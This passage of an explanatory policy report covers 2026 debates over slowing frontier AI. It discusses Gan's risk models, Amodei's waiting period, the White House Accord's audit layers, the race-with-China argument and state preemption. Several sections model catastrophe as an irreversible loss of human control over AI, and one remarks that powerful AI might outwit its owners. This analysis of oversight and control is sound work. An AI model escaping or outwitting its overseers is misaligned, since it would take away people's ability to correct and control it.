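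The thresholds would have to be in place before companies reached them. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, an agency that takes 14 months to agree on a threshold will be regulating agents that can handle tasks four times as long as they could when it started. The plan also relies on incentives, but a company that expects automated research to win it the whole market would want a great deal of money to give that up, and Anthropic already seems to put research ahead of some paying customers.

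IFP recommends 23 preparatory measures, some of which address these problems. They include more disclosure from companies about automated research, a budget of at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and technology to verify what happens inside a data centre. Without such technology, neither the United States nor China could tell whether the other was keeping to an agreement.

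Other measures on the list would speed AI up. IFP asks Congress to make sure that the country has enough electricity for AI and that companies can build data centres. It argues that a larger American lead would give the government more time and leverage later. But a lead improves safety only if the government is willing to give up some of it. Otherwise, the extra data centres will speed up the research that IFP may one day want to slow.

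### What the extra time is worth

Under the institute's plan, the compute could go to either wider use or safety research. A model by Gan, the economist whose formula appears above, suggests that the two are far from equivalent if the danger is losing control of AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator can make two promises at once. The first is a ceiling on risk, set at about a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per month. The second is a deadline that requires each advance in capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, so that a rival country cannot take the lead.

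#### What the model assumes

At full speed, a single company gives 45 per cent of its compute to customers, 50 per cent to research on better models and 5 per cent to safety research. Compute and research productivity grow as in the 18-month scenario described earlier. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous.

Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In this model, a powerful AI system adds risk every month it exists, and each advance to a stronger one adds a risk that doesn't shrink if the company goes slower. Slowing down without learning anything therefore slightly increases the total risk, because people spend longer exposed to existing systems.

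A pause therefore makes the next model safer if the company uses its research compute for safety research. If it gives all that compute to customers instead, it builds up no safety knowledge, and the next model is just as dangerous when it arrives. Gan leaves out defences outside the company, such as cybersecurity, which society could improve during either kind of pause.

#### What it compares

Gan compares six rules, most of them based on proposals by the AI Futures Project:

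- **Compute floors** reserve minimum shares for customers and for safety research, such as 70 and 25 per cent.
- **A pause for customers** moves all compute to serving them.
- **A pause for safety** moves the compute used for capability research to safety research.
- **A lag** makes researchers use older models, for example from nine months earlier. Amodei's waiting period is a shorter version.
- **A safety floor** takes compute from customers for safety research and leaves capability research alone.
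- **A risk ceiling** makes the company slow down whenever the monthly danger would exceed the limit, and use the freed compute for safety.

The first five rules govern how a company uses its compute or models, so a regulator can predict the delay they cause but not the danger that remains. The ceiling instead sets the level of danger allowed, which leaves the length of the delay uncertain. It is also the hardest rule to enforce, because someone has to measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

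#### What it finds

Whether both promises can be kept depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody knows. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety knowledge, so researchers must halve the danger almost six times to bring it under the ceiling. Each halving takes about 2.9 months with all the company's compute, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, counting 18 months of full-speed development and 12 months of permitted delay. Keeping both promises is therefore impossible if safety research is less than 57 per cent (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes.

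Developing the models also takes time and compute, so safety research must be somewhat more productive than that minimum. Gan proposes that the company spend the delay on safety research alone, then follow its original development path. It can do this because its compute keeps growing. After a year it has four times as much, so it can carry out its original research programme with one eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety or customers. Under this policy, the company keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least about 21 per cent more productive than the minimum.

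| | Full speed | Learn first, just productive enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 8% |
| Value of AI services lost over five years | none | 13% |
| Value lost over the first two years | none | all of it |

In this version, customers would get nothing for two years, and no company could survive that without outside money. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the version of the policy that loses the least value needs only 7.5 months of safety work at the start and loses 4.1 per cent of the five-year value.

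The percentages depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements, including its estimate of a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Someone who puts that chance at 5 per cent would see much less reason to give up any services. Gan also does not model how a rival would respond. A sounder conclusion is that research into how productive safety work is would be valuable, because a regulator who knew more could promise the same safety while giving up fewer services.

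In the model's terms, Amodei's case for pacing, that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, depends on how productive safety research is. He may be right that today's models have made such research far more productive, but that claim does not yet give regulators a figure they could use. Lifland thinks many years are needed. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would have to wait for its benefits.

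### Who should decide the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting AI companies shape their own regulation. Karpf, who has long analysed the manifestos of technology executives, argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they became inconvenient. Amodei was worried enough to write an essay, Karpf notes, but not to delay the company's sale of shares. (OpenAI did put off its own sale beyond 2026, saying that it was continuing its safety efforts.)

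Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors are backed by the power of the state and the threat of heavy fines, which evaluators invited by a company lack. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs at the company they are meant to check. If they earn as much, someone with a stake in the industry will probably be paying them. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the energy company's fraud.

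The second essay answers part of this. Amodei now wants the law to require evaluators at every frontier company, along with tests by government agencies or organisations they license. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he also says that states should be free in most areas to pass stricter laws than Congress, and that obeying AI safety laws should not protect companies from lawsuits. So he does not seem to want the industry to regulate itself. But until such a law passes, Anthropic decides what its evaluators may see and publish, as its redactions to METR's October assessment showed. Even under such a law, the problem of pay would remain unless the government paid evaluators well or barred them from joining the companies they had inspected.

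A broader objection is that the public never chose this project at any speed. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people, and nobody would. In reply to similar criticism, Amodei has said that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes. In the first essay, he argued that slower progress would give the public more time to deliberate. That deliberation could lead to a decision he opposes, such as a complete halt.

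### Keeping the lead

Leading companies may also favor pacing because it would protect their position. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and if every company kept its commercial position, the leader would stay ahead.

Whether a rule to slow down helps the leading company depends on its design. If every company must slow down in the same proportion, the leader stays ahead and keeps its customers for longer. If the rule covers only models that advance the frontier, it holds back the leader while its rivals catch up. Amodei's waiting period is closer to the second kind, since it would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities. Costly testing favours large companies, though a start-up would not face it until it trained a frontier model. Fixed compliance costs therefore give more reason to suspect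 self-interest than the waiting period does, since the waiting period would probably hold Anthropic back more than any other company if it is ahead.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers pointed out that in February the company had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

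The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. Both groups could agree that Anthropic's conduct contradicts its warnings, but safety researchers would want the company to slow down, while accelerationists would want it to stop issuing alarming warnings.

Anthropic's defenders can point to the steps it announced twelve days later, which included a delay that no law required. RogerDearnaley thought moving so many researchers to safety work showed that the company was really willing to make sacrifices. But the critics are still right about the abandoned commitments. Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself and can end the 14-day waiting period whenever it likes. The accusation of racing is also hard to dismiss because METR finds the company's progress twice as fast as a year ago.

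### An accelerationist case for pacing

Rao defends pacing on accelerationists' own terms, though they might be expected to oppose it. Rao's motto adapts a military saying, "slow is smooth, and smooth is fast". A soldier who reloads a rifle in a hurry may drop the magazine and take longer than one who moves with care. Applied to AI, the idea is that developers who avoid serious accidents will make faster progress in the long run.

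IFP similarly argues that reducing risks may be necessary for rapid progress to last. An accident could lead engineers to withdraw a model, customers to cancel contracts or legislators to ban new data centres. Someone who wants AI to advance quickly should therefore weigh the certain delay from pacing against the chance that an accident causes a much longer one.

Suppose that a serious accident would lead to a two-year ban on frontier training. By Lifland's estimates, a 60 to 90-day waiting period causes a delay of 3.5 to 5 months. The wait would save time on average if it reduced the chance of the ban by more than 15 to 21 percentage points. The 14-day wait causes a delay of only about four weeks, so it would need to reduce that chance by about 4 points. An accelerationist could reasonably accept the shorter wait and reject the longer one.

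Pacing could fail this test because governments might not respond to an accident with a long ban, and the slower company might suffer for an accident at a faster one. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI kept releasing new models and the frontier kept advancing. An accelerationist who expects the same after the next accident has little reason to accept any delay to prevent it.

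## The White House answer: stay ahead of China and let companies police themselves

In his first essay, Amodei asked the American government for help, including an antitrust waiver so that rival AI companies could agree on safety measures. President Trump dismissed the idea within days. His administration arranged a voluntary agreement on safety checks instead, and defended continuing at full speed as the way to stay ahead of China.

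### Replies to the call for a slowdown

On 13 September 2026, at his golf resort in Ireland, Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). He conceded that guardrails were possible, but Stanciuc reports that he blamed the demand for them on "negative forces" who talked about "things that won't happen". The next day, in a live phone call with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, Trump called the warnings a hoax. Huang, whose company might sell fewer chips in a slowdown, also considers the risks overblown.

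Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, who invests in technology companies, assumed instead that regulation could benefit them. He suspected Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Amodei wanted rules to protect established companies from newer rivals. Sacks added that AI companies fear lawsuits over cyberattacks by their products. He may be right about the motives, but the companies' warnings could still be true.

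Sacks did not object to a company slowing down on its own, and told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". A single company doesn't need permission, but Amodei thought one company's restraint would not be enough, and had asked for the waiver so that several could coordinate.

*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Reuters reports of two more replies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Amodei had proposed a slower pace, not a moratorium. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said AI laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China.

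The administration does not always leave safety to the companies. In June it banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared people could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that the administration had to use export-control law because the country has no law on AI safety.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta. Despite its title, the Accord covers AI in general. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for the technology (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

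According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company that trains or deploys frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also prevent models from hacking into other systems.
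2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord creates no legal duties, although its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", whereas Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

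Trump then announced a new task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported on 4 October that its members would include Vance and Bessent. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let in outside evaluators, so the Accord is probably a bigger change for the other four companies. It does not require any of them to publish their audit results, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a strict auditor from a lenient one. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the Accord also does not address how fast the companies may develop AI.

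### Why rivals go faster than they would together

Gan's paper examines how much competition between AI companies speeds up development. Its scenario covers the same stretch of development as Gan's others, which takes 18 months at full speed. Three companies each choose how much of their compute to use for capability research. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers.

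A catastrophe at any of the companies destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, all three keep a valuable business and one also wins a prize, such as market leadership. A company that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals wins the prize 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together.

Each company has to decide whether to wait another month. Waiting reduces hazard, a running total of danger in which 12 points correspond to about an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe. If all three companies wait together, the only cost is getting their money a month later. Gan puts that cost at 0.25 per cent, so waiting is worthwhile if it removes more than 0.25 points of hazard.

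A company that waits alone also becomes less likely to win the prize, so it loses another 2.5 per cent, for a total of 2.75 per cent. Its delay makes only its own research safer, and so removes a third as much hazard as a delay by all three. The company will therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three would remove more than 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3, points of hazard. That is 33 times as much as the three would require if they decided together.

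| | Compute spent on research | Length of the stretch | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three rivals | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four rivals | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under the best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The best common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

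Gan chose the reward for arriving early so that three rivals would spend half their compute on research, so the model doesn't prove that competition causes companies to race. It does show that, if the danger is as high as 75 per cent, impatience and the sharing of risk alone cannot explain such a fast race. Nearly abandoning research also looks too attractive in the model, because the companies get no income from customers along the way.

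The result changes if AI is less dangerous. With a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4 per cent, and competition for the prize explains less of the difference. If the chance is below about 12 per cent, the companies would spend more than half their compute on research even if they gained nothing by arriving early. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Someone who accepts those figures can't use this model to blame competition for the speed of AI development.

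The model also applies to Sacks's advice that a worried company should just slow down. If one of the three companies cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. If the prize were smaller, rivals might respond to a small cut by speeding up.

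A less obvious way to slow the race is for every company to publish its discoveries immediately. No company could then get ahead by doing more research, and in the model they all slow to the pace the common rule sets. But real companies publish late and keep many discoveries private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, the White House's main worry, who could read whatever American companies published.

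### Whether "press ahead, with audits" is neutral

Basu summarised the terms of the Accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Whether this position is neutral on speed depends on what it is compared with.

Compared with having no Accord, the effect on speed is probably small and could be an increase or a decrease. An audit might find a fault that keeps a new model out of the company's own research for 14 days. If that happened with every new model at every company, the total delay would be about four weeks, based on Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's waiting period. But under the four layers, a company is asked to fix faults and can keep using the model in the meantime.

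In Gan's model, safer development encourages companies to hurry, as a driver with better brakes might drive faster. If the Accord led all companies to raise safety research from 5 to 10 per cent of their compute, they would also raise capability research from 50 to 59 per cent. Research would then run about 9 per cent faster, by the square-root formula, but the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to 67.5 per cent. The model probably exaggerates this speedup, because the extra compute comes from serving customers, and real companies would be much less willing to give them up.

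AI would clearly advance faster under the White House position than under a pacing law. Lifland estimates that the 60- to 90-day wait Amodei later proposed would delay AI by 3.5 to 5 months if it applied to every company. Congress had no firm plan for such a law, so most of that delay would not have happened anyway. If the president's support would have raised the chance of passing one from zero to 20 per cent, an invented figure, then his opposition brings AI forward by 0.7 to 1 month on average. The whole American programme of data centres and electricity speeds AI up by about as much.

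Trump also backed more data centres when he announced the Accord, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The wider policy is therefore not neutral, even if the Accord itself is.

### The race argument

The administration's main reason for pressing ahead is the race argument. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) analyse an ambitious version, which holds that a country should, in its own interest, be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first.

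They find four assumptions behind this view:

1. Building AGI soon is possible.
2. A country that controls AGI while its rivals don't gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world.
3. Every country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing or is likely to start.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the first and third, and dispute the second and fourth.

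#### AGI soon

The first assumption is easier to defend now than when they wrote. AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors, and METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in a year.

Trump expects AI to be powerful enough to decide which country wins, which fits awkwardly with his dismissal of the danger that it could escape human control. AI could be that powerful and still stay under control, as missiles do. But a system that can outwit a rival army may also be able to outwit its owners, so people who rely on its power need a separate reason to expect it to obey them.

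#### A decisive advantage

A country whose AI was one step ahead wouldn't necessarily defeat its rival, even if very advanced AI might easily defeat a country that had only today's models. If progress comes in many small steps, the leader may need to be fifteen steps ahead. Rivals can prevent this by copying the leader's methods, training on its models' outputs, stealing the models or sabotaging its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which level five would stop the best-resourced state hackers. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three.

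Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, also argues that leads in AI don't last. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. More recent figures only partly support this argument, because America's lead is small but has lasted longer than that trend suggested. Qi reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7 per cent, so it had stopped shrinking. Qi also quotes a JPMorgan analysis, which found that Chinese models released in the summer of 2026 came close to the American frontier but that the United States still led.

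A small lead could also grow if AI speeds up its own development. In Gan's scenario, capability rises from 0 to 100 over the stretch. Suppose a rival follows the same path six months behind.

| Months since the leader started | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 12 | 29 | 10 | 19 |
| 18 | 100 | 29 | 71 |

The lead stays at six months, but the gap in capability becomes seven times as large. This is a serious reply to Abiri, whose figures come from a period when AI contributed less to its own progress. The reply holds only if the rival can't steal or copy the leader's models and the leader keeps control of them. A company that rushes through the last few months, when most of the progress happens, is more likely to lose that control.

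#### Who gets the advantage

The third assumption is plausible, because most people would not want an authoritarian government to dominate the world. But it relies on thinking of a country as the single owner of its AI. In the United States, private companies own the most capable models, and the White House approach lets those companies police themselves. If the advantage is as large as proponents of the race argument claim, the government also has good reason to worry about an American company holding that advantage.

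The assumption is as much a reason to protect models as to build them quickly. If a foreign state can steal the winning model, an American company that builds it quickly mostly helps that state. Yet the AI Action Plan did not make its help for data centres conditional on protecting models.

#### Whether China is racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies gave away their best models. They also cited research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no evidence in public statements or known investments that China was pursuing such a race.

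Chinese companies have since become stronger competitors. JPMorgan describes China as competing "aggressively on cost, openness and distribution". This is stronger evidence of a race for customers than of a race for AGI, and a country determined to gain a decisive advantage would be unlikely to let its rivals download its best models. But Chinese companies could stop releasing their models at any time, and a secret government programme would not appear in published figures. The fourth assumption is therefore uncertain, and American policy may help make it true.

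### What each side gains by holding back

The race argument resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two players each do better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with prisoner's dilemma payoffs and then revise them twice.

| Outcome for one country | Original payoff | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting the decisive advantage |
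|---|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first revision makes a mutual race worse because AI might escape control, a small group might use it to seize power, or a country that feared losing might start a preventive war. AI could also help a country find its enemy's nuclear submarines, which would make a first strike more tempting. Making AI do what its owners intend would by itself remove only the danger of AI escaping control. Obedient AI might help with the other dangers, but addressing them also requires laws, treaties and institutions, which a race doesn't leave time to develop.

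A race also weakens safety research. Much of that research consists of testing whether models are dangerous, and a warning is useful only if the developer can then stop. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

The second revision reflects doubts that the winner would dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But on the final payoffs, racing gives the same result as restraint if the rival holds back (3 in both cases) and a better one if the rival races (1 instead of 0). A government that sees any chance of its rival racing would therefore still race.

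Their case therefore also depends on the claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that China races if the United States does. On the final payoffs, racing is then worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.2, to the United States. Holding back is worth more if it lowers China's chance of racing to below 60 per cent. On the original payoffs, that chance would have to fall below 27 per cent.

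Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the payoffs only to rank the outcomes, so the exact percentages mean little. But the table does show that the two sides should argue about how much American restraint would influence China, since restraint makes sense if that influence is large enough. An agreement with inspections and penalties would influence China more than restraint alone. Cooperation could also bring benefits that the table omits, such as shared safety research.

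A third option is deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any rival project that gets too close to superintelligence. This could slow both countries down for a while. But if cyberattacks stopped working, they would have to threaten missile strikes instead, and a mistaken belief about one data centre could start a war.

#### Rules and speed

In Washington, people often use the race argument against regulation in general. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and denies that removing rules greatly speeds up innovation. Clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Abiri credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD.

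If Abiri is right, deregulation speeds up AI less than its critics fear, because the rules it removes did little to slow companies down. This is plausible for reporting duties and safety tests, but it can't be true of a rule like Amodei's waiting period, which is meant to slow companies down.

### What a lead could be used for

The best case for staying ahead rests on safety and doesn't require enthusiasm for speed. A leading country can slow down near the most dangerous stage and remain in front, while a country that is behind must hurry or give up. Safety researchers also learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, and may be able to use them as assistants. On this view, the United States should build a lead now and use it to slow down for safety later.

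Gan's figures suggest that a common rule delaying American companies by at most 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent. If America led China by 12 months, it could adopt that rule without falling behind. A six-month lead would allow a shorter delay, and so a smaller reduction in risk.

This defence fits the export controls on chips, which are meant to lengthen the lead by slowing China. It also fits Amodei's position better than Trump's, because Amodei wants to use some of the lead for safety, while Trump says he wants to keep it and treats the reasons for using it that way as a hoax.

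### The view from China

Global Times, the state-owned newspaper that published Qi's article, presented both American camps as trying to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told the newspaper that American officials want to keep their country's technological dominance, and that AI companies call for a slowdown because Chinese models are catching up. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," Ma said. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not put them far enough ahead.

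The newspaper has an obvious reason to discredit American motives, and Ma's prediction that no company would slow down was too sweeping. Two and a half months later, Anthropic briefly postponed training its next model. The charge of containment is better founded. Amodei's essay proposing the slowdown also urged the government to tighten chip controls and crack down on Chinese companies that train on American models' outputs. Someone in Beijing could reasonably read this as an offer to slow down once China can no longer catch up.

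Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, blamed zero-sum thinking, saying Americans assume "that other countries will do to them what they would do to others". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper the global governance of AI, and called for open and inclusive development. Neither offered to slow China's laboratories. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China didn't slow down too.

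These reactions matter for the fourth assumption. If Chinese officials think an American slowdown is a trick, the slowdown will do little to stop them from racing, and the United States will gain less by holding back. Easing chip controls in return for inspections might make an offer to slow down more credible, but it would also leave China with more compute if the agreement failed.

### Rivalry without a love of speed

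An official who wishes every country would slow down, and supports staying ahead only because of China, is not an accelerationist by belief.

If we judge by intention, whether an official is an accelerationist depends on how they try to stay ahead. An official who funds data centres so that American companies develop better models sooner intends to speed AI up, even if they regret the race, while one who only tries to slow China down does not. An official who merely refuses to slow American companies is an accelerationist only under the loose definition, which covers anyone who opposes restraints.

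A policy has the same effect whatever its motive. But rivalry can multiply that effect if China responds by building more, and the official should count China's response as part of the result.

An official who wants to speed up AI reluctantly, out of rivalry with China rather than enthusiasm, would accept an agreement for both countries to slow down if each could verify the other's compliance. Trump has given little sign that he would, because he rejects the warnings themselves as well as the idea of slowing down alone. He also promised on the day of the Accord not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. This is closer to a belief in accelerationism than the argument for racing China requires. Bessent sounds more reluctant, since he wants AI laboratories to answer for what they create, but his reported remarks don't show whether he would accept a mutual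 slowdown.

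## Two opposite legislative programmes: blocking state AI laws and banning superintelligence

The White House Accord creates no legal duties, so binding rules for AI have to come from Congress or the states. Since 2025, accelerationists have campaigned to stop states from making such rules. At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced models.

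### The campaign against state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Congress often overrides state law when it sets a national standard, which lawyers call preemption. This moratorium set no national standard, and Leicht calls that kind of preemption "empty" in *Failing the Future*. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1.

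Republicans in Congress tried again that November to block state AI laws. *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025), published by LawAI, the institute where Winter and Bullock work, points to a difficulty with exempting "generally applicable" state laws. A law against discrimination in hiring applies to every employer, but it is unclear whether it would still qualify for the exemption if a legislature amended it to cover hiring software. LawAI thought the courts might take years to settle what the phrase means. In the meantime, companies would not have known which laws they had to obey, which is the kind of uncertainty that supporters of preemption say they want to remove.

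In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The White House also pressed state legislatures not to pass AI bills.

The campaign's super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its backers included Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both of whom have money at stake in AI regulation. Brockman later co-wrote OpenAI's proposal to limit how capable superintelligence becomes. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent heavily against a few critics and frightened much of Congress.

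One of the fund's first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leicht argues that this was a poor choice because the attacks raised Bores's profile and brought him donations. Leicht also argued before the vote that even a defeat for Bores would not frighten other politicians much, since people would dispute whether the fund had caused it.

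Leicht judged that the campaign had reached a stalemate by spring 2026, with neither a moratorium nor substantial regulation. By the end of the year, it had still not stopped the states from pursuing AI laws. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that Governor Newsom signed an order in September to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. On 8 December a California senator introduced a bill that would limit how much compute the largest AI companies use for research.

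### Why going faster might be safer

A company that sells one model throughout the country has to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere or make a separate version for that state. California's legislature, which represents about one American in nine, could in practice set the rules for everyone. Fifty sets of reporting duties would also burden a ten-person start-up more than they would Google. These are good reasons to replace state rules with national ones, but they don't justify having no rules.

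The AI Now Institute doubts that AI companies want national rules. It notes that Altman told a congressional hearing that regulation was "essential", and that fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against a state safety measure. OpenAI said at the time that such rules should come from the federal government. That position is consistent with Altman's testimony if the company also works for a federal law.

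James Pethokoukis, of the American Enterprise Institute, defends speed itself in *AI acceleration*, an early 2025 essay in Faster, please! He draws on a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and the economist Philip Trammell about technologies that could cause human extinction. They argue that moving faster is often safer in the long run because people spend less time in each dangerous stage.

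If each year before safe advanced AI arrives carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be 18 per cent over 20 years and 5 per cent over five.

But the danger may come from each new generation of AI rather than from the time between generations. If each generation carries a 2 per cent risk when it arrives, the total risk is 18 per cent at any speed. If slower progress gives researchers time to halve the risk of each generation, the total falls to 10 per cent. In Gan's model, which includes both kinds of danger, a delay lowers the risk only if researchers use it for safety work. The accelerationist conclusion therefore depends on people learning little from the extra time.

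Aschenbrenner and Trammell also argue that richer societies spend more on safety. Countries that industrialised accepted dirty air at first and cleaned it up once they could afford to, and the risk of extinction might rise and then fall in the same way. The argument is more convincing for technologies that spread over generations. If the most dangerous period lasts 18 months, as in Gan's scenario, governments will have little time to turn new wealth into better protection.

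Pethokoukis also reports a contrary result from the Stanford economist Chad Jones, who finds that people who dislike risk should be very cautious about pursuing AI for economic growth alone. Even unlimited wealth might not justify a chance of extinction. Jones makes an exception if AI lets people live longer, the same benefit Barnett's case for acceleration relies on.

Pethokoukis prefers targeted regulation to a general slowdown, and lists policies from Aschenbrenner's earlier writing, including tighter security at AI companies, government oversight and a nonproliferation agreement. Imposing a moratorium on state AI laws without replacing them would provide none of these.

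### Leicht's advice to accelerationists

Leicht thinks that accelerationists need to support some regulation if they want AI to keep advancing. Blocking every bill delays regulation, but the blockers have no part in writing the law that eventually passes. It also leaves the least careful companies free to cause harm, which turns the public against the whole industry. Leicht expects capabilities to become widely available about nine months after they first appear at the frontier, so a model that only a few trusted customers can use today could be available to criminals within a year.

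Leicht worries most about the 2028 presidential primaries, where a moderate candidate facing a rival who wants to halt AI will need to point to something Congress has done about the danger. Leicht therefore wants accelerationists to help pass a law in 2027 that includes support for workers and oversight by outside experts, and to spend their money helping moderates instead of attacking them.

The Sanders bill came about five months after Leicht's essay and is the kind of proposal Leicht expected to fill the gap. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) takes the bill as a sign that Sanders sees an audience for much more aggressive policies, and notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, have both campaigned against data centres. But one bill with little chance of passing doesn't prove that a backlash will win. An accelerationist who expects another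 few years of stalemate could reasonably prefer stalling, because AI might advance very far in that time.

### What blocking state laws does to the pace

Repealing the frontier-model laws in California and New York would hardly speed up AI, because they require little that companies were not already doing. Repeal would save lawyers some time, but it would not provide more chips or electricity.

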